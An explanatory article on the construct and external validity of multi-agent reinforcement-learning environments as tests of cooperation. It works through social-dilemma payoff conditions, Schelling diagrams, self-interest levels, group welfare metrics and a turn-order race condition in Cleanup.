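# Validity of multi-agent reinforcement-learning environments as models of cooperation

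## Multi-agent environments and the claim that they model cooperation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn in a shared environment, usually a simulated game. Each agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The environment includes the game's states and rules, what each agent can observe, and what earns reward.

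Researchers use many multi-agent environments to study cooperation. Agents fight StarCraft skirmishes as a team, cook soup in a cramped kitchen, or pick apples in an orchard that overharvesting can destroy. When scores rise, researchers often report that the agents have learned to cooperate. Whether the scores support that claim depends on what the game rewards and what the researchers mean by cooperation.

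### Learning with several agents

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game called Level-Based Foraging, in which agents move around a grid looking for food. Every agent and every food item has a level, and agents can load an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. As a small example, suppose the grid has two agents of level 1 and one item of level 2, so neither agent can load it alone. Suppose also that both receive a reward of 1 when they load it together, and that an episode (one play of the game) ends then or after fifty steps.

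Each agent follows a policy, a learned rule that turns its observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action. At first the probabilities are nearly equal and the agents wander. Eventually both happen to stand beside the food and choose to load at the same step, and they receive the reward. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to it more probable. After enough episodes the agents walk straight to the food. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, which is what papers usually plot.

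Learning with a partner is harder than learning alone for two reasons. First, the partner is part of each agent's environment, and its behavior changes as it learns. Loading food is nearly always a wasted move while the partner wanders, but nearly always earns a reward once the partner has learned to wait at the food. Second, it is hard to work out which agents earned the reward. In an example from a University of Edinburgh lecture (2025), several agents perform the "collect" action at the same step and each receive +1, although one of them contributed nothing. The agents cannot tell this from the reward alone, so the idle agent also becomes more likely to repeat its useless action. A high team return is therefore not proof that every agent contributed.

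### The formal models

The general model of such a game is the partially observable stochastic game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use essentially the same model under the name "partially observable Markov game". *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) writes it as a tuple, an ordered list of parts, to which it is common to add a discount factor:

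⟨S, N, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, γ⟩

- S is the set of states. A state describes the whole game at one moment: in the foraging example, where the agents and the food are and what levels they have.
- N is the number of agents.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, such as the four moves and "load".
- P is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all agents together.
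- Rᵢ is agent i's reward function, which assigns agent i a number for each state and joint action.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, for example the contents of the nearby squares.
- Oᵢ is the observation function, which determines the observation agent i receives in each state.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value.

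Agent i looks for a policy πᵢ, based on its own past observations and actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗrᵢ,ₜ]. The transition function P and the reward function Rᵢ both depend on all agents' actions, so a policy can be scored only alongside particular policies for the other agents.

*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) as the special case in which all the reward functions are equal, R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) write it as ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩, where U is the set of actions, Z the set of observations and n the number of agents, while S, P, O and γ keep their earlier roles. The only real change is that a single team reward r replaces the list of individual rewards. The process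 is called decentralised because each agent must choose its actions using only its own past observations and actions. The algorithm may still use the full state during training, when everything runs in one simulator.

### Coordination and cooperation

Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they can still face a hard problem. Papoudakis and colleagues include a small example in their benchmark, the climbing game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions and both receive the reward assigned to that pair of actions.

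| | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| First agent: 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent: 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best cell gives a reward of 11. While its partner is still choosing at random, the first agent gets average rewards of about 3.7, −7.7 and −6.3 from its three actions, so it learns to prefer action 1. The second agent gets about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so it learns to prefer action 3. Together these actions give a reward of 5. If the agents then improve their choices one at a time, they can reach 6 and then 7, but they get stuck there because either agent that moves alone towards the 11 gets −30. This is a failure of coordination, since the agents have the same goal but have difficulty matching their actions.

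Cooperation in a mixed-motive game is difficult for a different reason, which is that an agent can gain by not cooperating. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research on human cooperation, defines cooperation as an action that lowers the actor's payoff by c and raises somebody else's by a larger amount b. If b is 3 and c is 1, two agents that both help get 2 each, and two that both refuse get 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. Refusing gives an agent 1 more than helping whatever its partner does, so both agents have a reason to refuse, although both would be better off if both helped. This incentive problem is called the prisoner's dilemma, and agents don't solve it by getting better at matching each other's actions.

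The foraging game would become a dilemma of this sort if its rules let a single agent pick up food, rewarded only that agent, and let food regrow only where some remained. The grid and the moves would stay the same, so the look of an environment is a poor guide to the problem it poses.

The vocabulary in this literature can mislead because papers define cooperation differently. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coordination, where goals align, from cooperation, where conflict is possible, yet it also follows the common habit of labelling shared-reward games "cooperative". *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperation broadly as finding ways to improce joint welfare, which includes games of pure common interest and mixed motives and excludes only games of pure conflict. *Cooperative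 Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is stricter and treats pure common interest as "mere coordination", a particularly easy case that avoids the harder problems. "Easy" must refer to incentives here, because even a two-player shared-reward game with a fixed end can, in the worst case, take super-exponential time to solve under partial observation (*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*).

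Researchers who study animals and people also disagree about what counts as cooperation. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* gives two definitions: individuals acting together towards a shared goal, and behaviour that benefits a recipient and that natural selection favours because of that benefit. *The Relative Importance of “Cooperative Context” and Kinship in Structuring Cooperative Behavior* reports a dispute over an experiment in which Saami reindeer herders could give fuel to others but could not keep any. Critics of such games argue that they cannot measure cooperation because giving costs the player nothing. The reply is that this view is too narrow, since people who share preferences can cooperate at no cost.

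Other definitions describe an agent or measure its effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023) informally defines an agent's cooperative intelligence as how well it can pursue its own aims while also making the group better off, across many different settings and partners. Under that definition, one game with one set of partners can never be enough to show cooperative intelligence. The Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* describes work on a rigorous version as "early-stage" and warns that skills useful for cooperating, such as understanding others, also help an agent to deceive them. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) proposes a formal measure that compares the outcome an agent brought about with the outcome a self-interested actor would have brought about in its place, given how the others behaved.

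The same behaviour can count as cooperation under one of these definitions but not another. Two StarCraft units that concentrate their fire on one enemy cooperate in the loosest sense, because they act towards a shared goal. They do not cooperate under the cost-and-benefit definition, because neither gives anything up. They would also seem to show little cooperation when compared with a self-interested actor, since the selfish and helpful policies both maximise the same shared reward. It is clearest to use "coordination" for games where interests agree and "cooperation" for games where they partly conflict. When a paper's title uses the word "cooperative", readers need to check the reward function to see which kind of game it means.

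### The main environments

Multi-Particle Environments (MPE) are simple navigation tasks on a two-dimensional plane, which researchers use to test coordination while all the agents are still learning. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Spread, in which N agents must cover N landmarks without colliding. Spread has a shared reward, but some MPE tasks were designed to be competitive. To use two of these as shared-reward tasks, Papoudakis and colleagues had to let pretrained policies control the adversary and the prey.

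In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a separate agent controls each unit on one side of a short battle in the strategy game StarCraft II and sees only what lies within a fixed radius of that unit. The game's scripted program controls the enemy. Samvelyan and colleagues built 22 such scenarios to test whether independent agents can learn to coordinate from partial views. The agents share a reward, which by default is based on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory.

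Overcooked puts agents with a shared reward in a small kitchen, where they must place ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it as fast as they can. Its designers wanted to study coordination between AI systems and human partners.

Hanabi is a card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own. They can give one another a limited number of hints, and they try to play the cards of each colour in ascending order. Researchers use it to test whether agents can infer what a partner's hint implies beyond its literal content. The players share one score, and Dafoe and colleagues class both Hanabi and Overcooked as games of pure common interest.

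In Coins, two players on a small grid collect coins of two colours, one colour belonging to each player. A player gains reward for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces the other player's reward. Researchers use the game to test whether agents that learn independently, each with its own reward, can come to leave each other's coins alone.

Harvest tests whether agents can hold back in a commons dilemma, where pursuing private gain depletes a shared resource. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents play for 1,000 steps, each with its own reward, and can reduce one another's rewards with a "punishment beam".

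Cleanup, from the same work, instead requires agents to do unrewarded work for the group. Apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Rewards are again individual, so each agent does best if the others do the cleaning.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, a collection of such games for two to sixteen players, built to test how agents perform among unfamiliar agents. The collection includes versions of Harvest and Cleanup, purely competitive games, and games of pure common interest. Formally, each agent has its own reward function, but in some games these functions are identical for all agents or for members of the same team.

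Researchers cannot tell from an environment's name whether its agents share a reward. Giving every agent in Harvest the group's total reward turns it into a Dec-POMDP and removes the dilemma. There may be good reason to do this. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that shared-reward problems are easier to evaluate, because a score in a mixed-motive game depends on which other players the researchers chose. This has probably helped make shared-reward tasks so common in work on cooperation.

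### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Cooperation can't be observed directly either. An environment records returns, deliveries and battles won, and researchers have to justify inferring cooperation from these. A shared kitchen has face validity, meaning that it looks like a test of teamwork, but two cooks who each make soup alone and ignore each other might score well in it.

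External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting in which it was found. Suppose two cooks in a simulated kitchen really do divide the work and make way for each other, but only because they trained together for millions of steps. When paired with a new partner, each cook collides with them. The result shows coordination between the original two cooks, but it does not hold with new partners.

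Evidence for one kind of validity is not evidence for the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about a different sort of experiment. It also adds internal validity, which is whether the thing the experimenters varied caused the difference they saw.

### Three claims

A paper that reports high returns may be claiming that its algorithm learns faster than others, that its agents can cooperate, or that its results show how cooperation arises among people or deployed systems. These claims can be ranked by the rule in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In the paper's example, a system solves mathematics olympiad problems, and claiming that it has human-level mathematical reasoning requires more evidence than claiming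 that it can solve linear algebra exercises.

The claim about learning speed goes little beyond what was measured. Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. They tuned each algorithm separately for each environment, trained it from five random starting points, and averaged its returns over the whole of training, so that quick learners scored higher. Such a comparison needs internal validity, meaning fair tuning, enough repeated runs and equal treatment. It would hold even if agents could win while ignoring one another, but only for the tasks tested. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many algorithms with leading results on SMAC and on a football simulator may do worse than standard ones on other shared-reward tasks.

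High returns alone do not establish that agents have the ability to cooperate. Researchers must also show that the score depended on the agents responding to one another and not on a shortcut, a way to score well without that ability. In a mixed-motive game, they must show that defection was available, that it was rewarded, and that the agents were capable of learning it. The claim that agents can cooperate also applies beyond the training run. Agents that succeed only with the partners they trained with have learned a joint routine, which falls well short of cooperative intelligence as the Cooperative AI Foundation defines it.

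Hughes and colleagues claim, cautiously, that their results "help explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist". They gave agents an extra penalty for earning less than others, or for earning more, and in Harvest and Cleanup some groups with such penalties cooperated better than ordinary learners. The penalty comes from a model that economists have used to explain human behaviour in laboratory games, so the link to people is more than an analogy. The simulations establish that an aversion to unequal earnings can be enough to produce cooperation, for one learning algorithm in two games. To show that people cooperate for the same reason, researchers would need data on human behaviour in comparable situations, and would have to find that it changes in ways the model predicts and rival explanations do not.

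Deployed systems also need their own evidence, because the partners and incentives change. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, such as one inching forward at an intersection.

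## Checking that the rewards make cooperation a real choice

In Harvest, an agent that leaves an apple on the tree is holding back only if it would have gained by taking the apple. Before researchers study agents in a mixed-motive game, they therefore need to check that its rewards give each agent a reason to act against the group's interest. For a game with two players and two actions, this takes only simple arithmetic on four payoffs. Harvest has no action called "defect", so researchers have to estimate the payoffs from play, and the estimates depend on some of the researchers' own decisions.

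### The dilemma inequalities

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the game treats them alike. Four payoffs describe it:

- R (reward) is what each player gets when both cooperate.
- P (punishment) is what each gets when both defect.
- T (temptation) is what a defector gets against a cooperator.
- S (sucker) is what that cooperator gets.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

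1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect. Greed means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when the partner cooperates, and fear means that it does so when the partner defects. Three classic games differ in which of these they contain. The payoffs below are Leibo and colleagues' examples.

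| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns a higher reward by defecting, whatever the partner does. In Chicken (also known as Snowdrift), defecting earns more only against a cooperator, so a player who faces a defector does better to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, defecting earns more only against a defector, so two players who trust each other to cooperate have no reason to defect.

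Fear alone is weak evidence of a conflict of interest. In the climbing game described earlier, two agents receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. If "cooperate" means playing for the 11 and "defect" means playing for the 7, then R = 11, P = 7 and S = T = −30. These payoffs still meet all four conditions through fear. A researcher who wants to show that agents resisted a selfish temptation needs to find greed in the payoffs.

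### Estimating the payoffs of a long game

No single step in a long game amounts to cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to whole policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a game with two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting, whose expected returns meet the four conditions from at least one state. R is now a policy's return when both it and its partner's are cooperative, T is the return of a defecting policy when its partner's is cooperative, and S and P are defined in the same way.

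One of their two test games is Gathering. Two agents earn 1 for each apple they collect, and each apple reappears after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns nothing in itself, but a successful shooter has the apples to itself. The researchers estimated the payoffs in four steps:

1. They trained agents at many combinations of apple delay and removal time.
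2. They measured how often each policy fired. Agents fired often where apples were scarce and removals long, and seldom where apples were plentiful and removals short. The researchers labelled policies from the scarce settings defecting and policies from the plentiful settings cooperative.
3. They drew policies from the two sets, paired them for an episode, and entered the returns in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled. The result is an empirical payoff matrix.
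4. They checked the matrix against the inequalities, separately for each combination of delay and removal time.

Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never has time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some.

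In Wolfpack, the paper's other game, two wolves chase a prey. Wolves near the capture share in a reward, which is larger if both are there. The payoff matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or a Stag Hunt, depending on the size of the team bonus and how close a wolf had to be to share in the reward. Some settings produced no dilemma. A check on one version of an environment therefore does not cover a version with different parameters.

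The matrix also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, but a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to the harder skill in each game, which is aiming a beam at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

### Games with more than two players

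A payoff matrix for five players with two policies each has to cover 32 combinations, which makes it unwieldy. But if the players are interchangeable, a player's payoff depends only on its own policy and on how many of the others cooperate. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots this payoff as two lines against ℓ, the number of other players who cooperate. The line C(ℓ) shows the average return of a player who cooperates, and D(ℓ) shows the average return of a player who defects.

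Hughes and colleagues use these lines to define a sequential social dilemma for N players. In slightly simplified notation, their conditions are:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): everyone cooperating beats cooperating alone.
3. D(ℓ) > C(ℓ) when ℓ is small (fear), or when ℓ is large (greed), or both.

With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P. The list has no condition corresponding to 2R > T + S, so it allows games in which players would do better by taking turns at free-riding than if everyone always cooperated.

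If the defecting line is higher everywhere, universal defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player can gain by switching policy alone. If the lines cross, a player's best choice depends on how many others cooperate. A reader can also find the minimum viable coalition size, which is Du and colleagues' term for the smallest number of cooperators at which each cooperator does better than under universal defection. A larger number generally means that escaping the dilemma takes more coordination.

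Hughes and colleagues drew the diagrams for Cleanup and Harvest by forcing the behaviour they wanted. In Cleanup, they created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage them to clean. In Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. They trained the agents under these conditions and recorded the returns for each mixture of cooperators and free-riders. They concluded that the diagrams "prove that our environments are indeed social dilemmas", but the diagrams establish this only for the policies compared.

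Du and colleagues note that these definitions apply to symmetric games. When agents have unequal rewards or abilities, *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) plots separate lines for each type of agent.

### Coins worked through by hand

In Coins, a player gains 1 for taking any coin, and the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Suppose an episode supplies N coins of each colour, the players collect all of them, and they split evenly any coins they both try to take. A cooperator takes only coins of its own colour, while a defector takes every coin it can.

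- **Both cooperate.** Each player takes its own N coins, so R = N.
- **One defects.** The defector gets all N coins of its own colour, because the cooperator ignores them, and half of the cooperator's coins. So T = N + 0.5N = 1.5N. The cooperator earns 0.5N from the coins it reaches first and loses 2 for each of the 0.5N it misses, so S = 0.5N − N = −0.5N.
- **Both defect.** Each player takes half the coins of each colour and earns N, but loses 2 × 0.5N = N to the other player. So P = 0.

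The conditions all hold:

| Condition | In Coins |
|---|---|
| R > P | N > 0 |
| R > S | N > −0.5N |
| 2R > T + S | 2N > N |
| Greed: T > R | 1.5N > N |
| Fear: P > S | 0 > −0.5N |

Under these assumptions, Coins is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.5N and lowers the other player's by 1.5N, whatever the other player does. On a Schelling diagram, the defecting line is parallel to the cooperating line and 0.5N above it. With N = 2, the payoffs are 2, 3, 0 and −1, the same as in the earlier example, where helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

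*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) describes a version that lasts 500 steps on a five-by-five grid, with a maximum expected total return of about 50. That makes N about 25, so a lone defector would earn about 37.5 and its victim would lose about 12.5. Agents learn policies similar to the two in the calculation. According to *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), selfish agents learn to grab all the coins, while agents trained to be prosocial take only their own colour.

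The assumptions about supply and splitting are less secure. In the *JaxMARL* (2023) version, a new coin replaces each one a player takes, so the supply depends on how fast the players collect. If both players reach a coin at the same step, both collect it. In the extreme case where every contested coin ended in such a tie, T would rise to 2N and S would fall to −N. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the gain from defecting against a cooperator would double.

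### How much sharing removes the temptation

The inequalities establish that a temptation exists, but two games can both satisfy them and differ greatly in how strong the temptation is. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure its strength by the amount of reward agents would have to share to remove it. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own return and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

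R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' returns).

Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and the rest is split equally among the other agents. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice. At s = 1, agents keep all of their own reward. At s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, they all receive the same amount, so the game becomes a shared-reward task. A low s* indicates a severe dilemma, because agents must give away much of their reward before cooperating becomes their best choice.

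If each player in Coins keeps a fraction s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, two cooperators still receive N each. A player who defects against a cooperator receives 1.5Ns − 0.5N(1 − s), or 2Ns − 0.5N, which is less than N if s is below 0.75. A player who cooperates with a defector receives −0.5Ns + 1.5N(1 − s), or 1.5N − 2Ns, which is more than the 0 from defecting if s is below 0.75. The self-interest level is therefore 0.75, where a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

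The figure belongs to one set of rules, and papers use the name Coins for several. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives the penalty as 1 instead of 2. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes rewards of 1 for a coin of the player's own colour and 0.2 for other coins. With the same assumptions about supply and splitting, and no penalty in the last version, the payoffs are:

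| Rules | R | T | P | S | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any coin, penalty 2 | N | 1.5N | 0 | −0.5N | 0.75 |
| 1 for any coin, penalty 1 | N | 1.5N | 0.5N | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 for own colour, 0.2 for other | N | 1.1N | 0.6N | 0.5N | 0.83 |

All three are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Halving the penalty makes the dilemma harder to resolve by sharing, because a cooperator gives up just as much and does its partner less good. (The paper with the smaller penalty also puts the expected reward for collecting coins indiscriminately at 0. That is correct for a penalty of 2, so its description may contain a slip.)

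For larger games, Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They started with one agent and added others gradually, so that agents understood the game before they faced rivals. The agents first learned with s = 1, and s was then lowered in steps, so any cooperative behaviour had to displace selfish habits. For each game, they used five random starting points and took as their estimate the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured.

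In Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing without sharing rewards, but groups of five to seven depleted the orchard. With seven agents, the average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. Willis and colleagues therefore place the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. For Clean Up with seven agents, they place it between 0.25 and 0.29.

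These numbers are far lower than the 0.75 for Coins, and much of the gap comes from the number of agents. An agent that keeps 29% of its reward in a group of seven gives each of the others about 12%, so its own reward counts about 2.5 times as much as any other agent's. At the threshold, this ratio is 3 to 1 in Coins and between 2 and 2.5 to 1 in Clean Up. By this measure, Coins and Commons Harvest are close.

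The estimates also depend on what the learning algorithm can achieve. Willis and colleagues count a group as fully cooperative if it does as well as agents trained on a team reward. In Commons Harvest, even those agents collected less than one trained agent could collect alone. In a separate test, agents that had first learned the game alone also reached cooperation at a slightly higher s, though more slowly. The published level is best read as the amount of sharing that reliably gets agents to give up selfish habits, though less may sometimes be enough.

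The third game tested, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma by the paper's definition. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided equally among everyone, so that the eater gets 0.4. Green is the better choice even for a selfish agent, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and an agent that eats green ones later profits when others eat the new ones. Someone who had read only the list of rewards would probably have thought the game was a dilemma. Sharing rewards did not improve the group's results, and total reward was highest with one "defector" present.

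### Measuring what happens to the group

Once a game has passed the check, researchers need to describe how a group fares in it. One agent's return is a poor guide, since it can rise while the others' returns collapse. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced four measures for a game much like Harvest. For N agents with returns G₁ to G_N in an episode of L steps, they are:

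- **Efficiency** is the total reward per step, (G₁ + … + G_N)/L.
- **Equality** is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢGᵢ), or one minus the Gini coefficient. It equals 1 when all returns are the same and falls to 1/N when one agent gets everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A low value means that they took most of the reward early, as happens when they exhaust an orchard.
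- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step. An agent hit by a rival's "time-out beam" leaves the game for 25 steps, so frequent firing lowers the value.

Perolat and colleagues followed these measures through training. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered and collected apples inefficiently, and the orchard stayed healthy. They then became good at harvesting and destroyed it, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and then slightly passed their original levels. Peace fell steadily over the same period because the agents had learned to shoot one another. This left fewer of them to pick apples at any one time, which reduced overharvesting. Someone who looked only at efficiency and sustainability might have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

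The measures do not automatically work in other games. The equality measure was designed for returns that are never negative. In Coins, two defectors have an expected total return of 0, so the formula divides by zero.

Researchers also add measures specific to a game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine environments, measures cooperation in Clean Up by the amount of river that agents clean and in Coins by the number of own-colour coins each agent collects. The Coins measure can mislead when a defector meets a cooperator. In the calculation above, the defector collects all N of its own coins while the cooperator collects only half of its own, so the defector scores twice as high for cooperation. Demir and colleagues instead use the proportion of an agent's coins that are its own colour, which correctly ranks the cooperator (1) above the defector (two thirds).

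### Who decides which policies cooperate

Researchers have to label policies as cooperative or defecting before they can measure an empirical payoff matrix or a Schelling diagram, and they label the same behaviour differently. In Gathering, a policy that fires the beam counts as defecting. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, firing the beam helped the apples survive. In their plot comparing agents that fire with agents that do not, each agent did better by firing, but the group did best when seven agents did not fire. A universal ban on firing would therefore have looked cooperative but would not have been best for the group.

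The stage of training also matters. After 500 episodes, each extra agent that did not fire lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes in the same environment, once more than five agents were not firing, each additional one raised the returns of the agents that fired and lowered the returns of those that did not. Perolat and colleagues also drew diagrams that divided agents by speed, neural network size and how heavily they discounted future rewards. Such a diagram can be drawn for any two groups of policies, even if the difference between them has nothing to do with cooperation.

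Agreement between different labelling methods is more convincing than one diagram. Hughes and colleagues' defectors in Cleanup cannot clean at all, while Willis and colleagues' defectors in Clean Up do clean, but usually wait until the river is dirtier than cooperators would allow. Both comparisons found a dilemma, so the result does not depend on an extreme definition of free-riding. However, Willis and colleagues took each set of policies in their diagram from a single training run. They averaged over 225 episodes, which reduces the effect of chance within episodes but does not show how much another training run would differ.

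The mushroom game is the clearest case of a result that depends on training. Agents that met all their rivals at once learned to eat red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned little. Each would have earned more by switching to green, but the learning algorithm had failed to connect eating a green mushroom with rewards that arrived many steps later. Only agents trained with a gradually growing group learned the better policy. If the researchers had used only ordinary training, they could easily have mistaken the failure to learn for selfish behavior in a dilemma.

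Guo and colleagues also include a mushroom game in their suite and report that Schelling diagrams confirm the dilemmas in its environments. This need not contradict Willis and colleagues, because the layouts differ and the policies may differ too. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by the number of blue mushrooms eaten, which reward everyone except the eater. A game could pose a dilemma over whether to eat blue mushrooms without posing one over whether to eat green ones.

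Researchers can treat cooperation as a matter of degree instead of sorting policies into two groups. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) applies linear regression to data from play. In a dilemma, a player's own contribution should lower that player's payoff when other things are equal, while the group's total contribution should raise the group's payoff. This method needs no threshold, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a contribution, and the regression covers only the behaviour that players showed. Neither method rules out an untried policy that does better than all those compared, so researchers also search for an agent's best response to the others.

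Environments that vary their own rules are even harder to check. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with tens of millions of possible rule sets, and defines the dilemma conditions separately for each configuration. In its Clean Up variant, one cooperative agent in a mixed group kept the apples growing, which lowered its own return, as expected in a dilemma. But each model played only three sampled configurations per environment, and a Schelling diagram for one configuration would not show that the others are dilemmas too.

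## Finding advantages built in by turn order, labels and starting positions

The payoff calculations for Coins and the other symmetric games assumed that the players are interchangeable, but software can unintentionally break that assumption. An agent's seat is its index in the code, its starting position and its turn in the update order. If the same policy does better in one seat than in another, the environment has a built-in asymmetry, and part of the difference between agents' scores comes from the game rather than from what they learned. Even an asymmetry that favours no agent can change the results, because agents can use any visible difference between them to decide who does what.

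### Simultaneous moves in sequential code

In a partially observable stochastic game, all agents act at once, but ordinary programs only approximate this. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) points out that the environment has to update one agent at a time, in some internal order, unless programmers use complex parallel code.

The order in which the code moves agents matters only when their moves conflict. Suppose two agents step towards the same apple and the code always moves agent 1 first. Agent 1 gets the apple, and agent 2 is blocked because the square is occupied. If this happens 20 times in an episode, agent 1 gets all 20 apples, even if their policies are identical. Choosing who moves first at random with equal odds would give each agent about 10.

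Sequential updating also makes observations out of date. Both agents choose their actions based on what they saw before either moved, so agent 1 may have changed the state by the time agent 2's action takes effect. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the program happens to process the actions.

### The Cleanup fault

Terry and colleagues found a race condition in a popular open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents clear waste from a river. An agent cleans by firing a beam that travels up to five tiles forward, stopping at the first dirty tile and cleaning it. When two agents try to move to the same square, the code picks one at random, but it always fires the beams in order of agent index.

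Their example has two agents and two dirty river tiles, one near and one far. From position P, an agent can clean only the near tile. From position Q, an agent's beam runs over the near tile and on to the far one. Both agents fire in the same step.

1. **Agent 1 is at P and agent 2 is at Q.** Agent 1 fires first and cleans the near tile. Agent 2's beam passes over it and cleans the far tile. The agents have cleaned two tiles.
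2. **The labels are the other way round.** Agent 1, now at Q, fires first, and its beam stops at the near tile and cleans it. Agent 2 fires from P, where the only tile it can reach is already clean. The agents have cleaned one tile.

The positions and actions are the same in both cases, but the group gets half as much done in the second. The fault also distorts any measure of cooperation that counts cleaned tiles, because the agent at P gets credit for one tile in the first case and none in the second, though it acts the same way in both.

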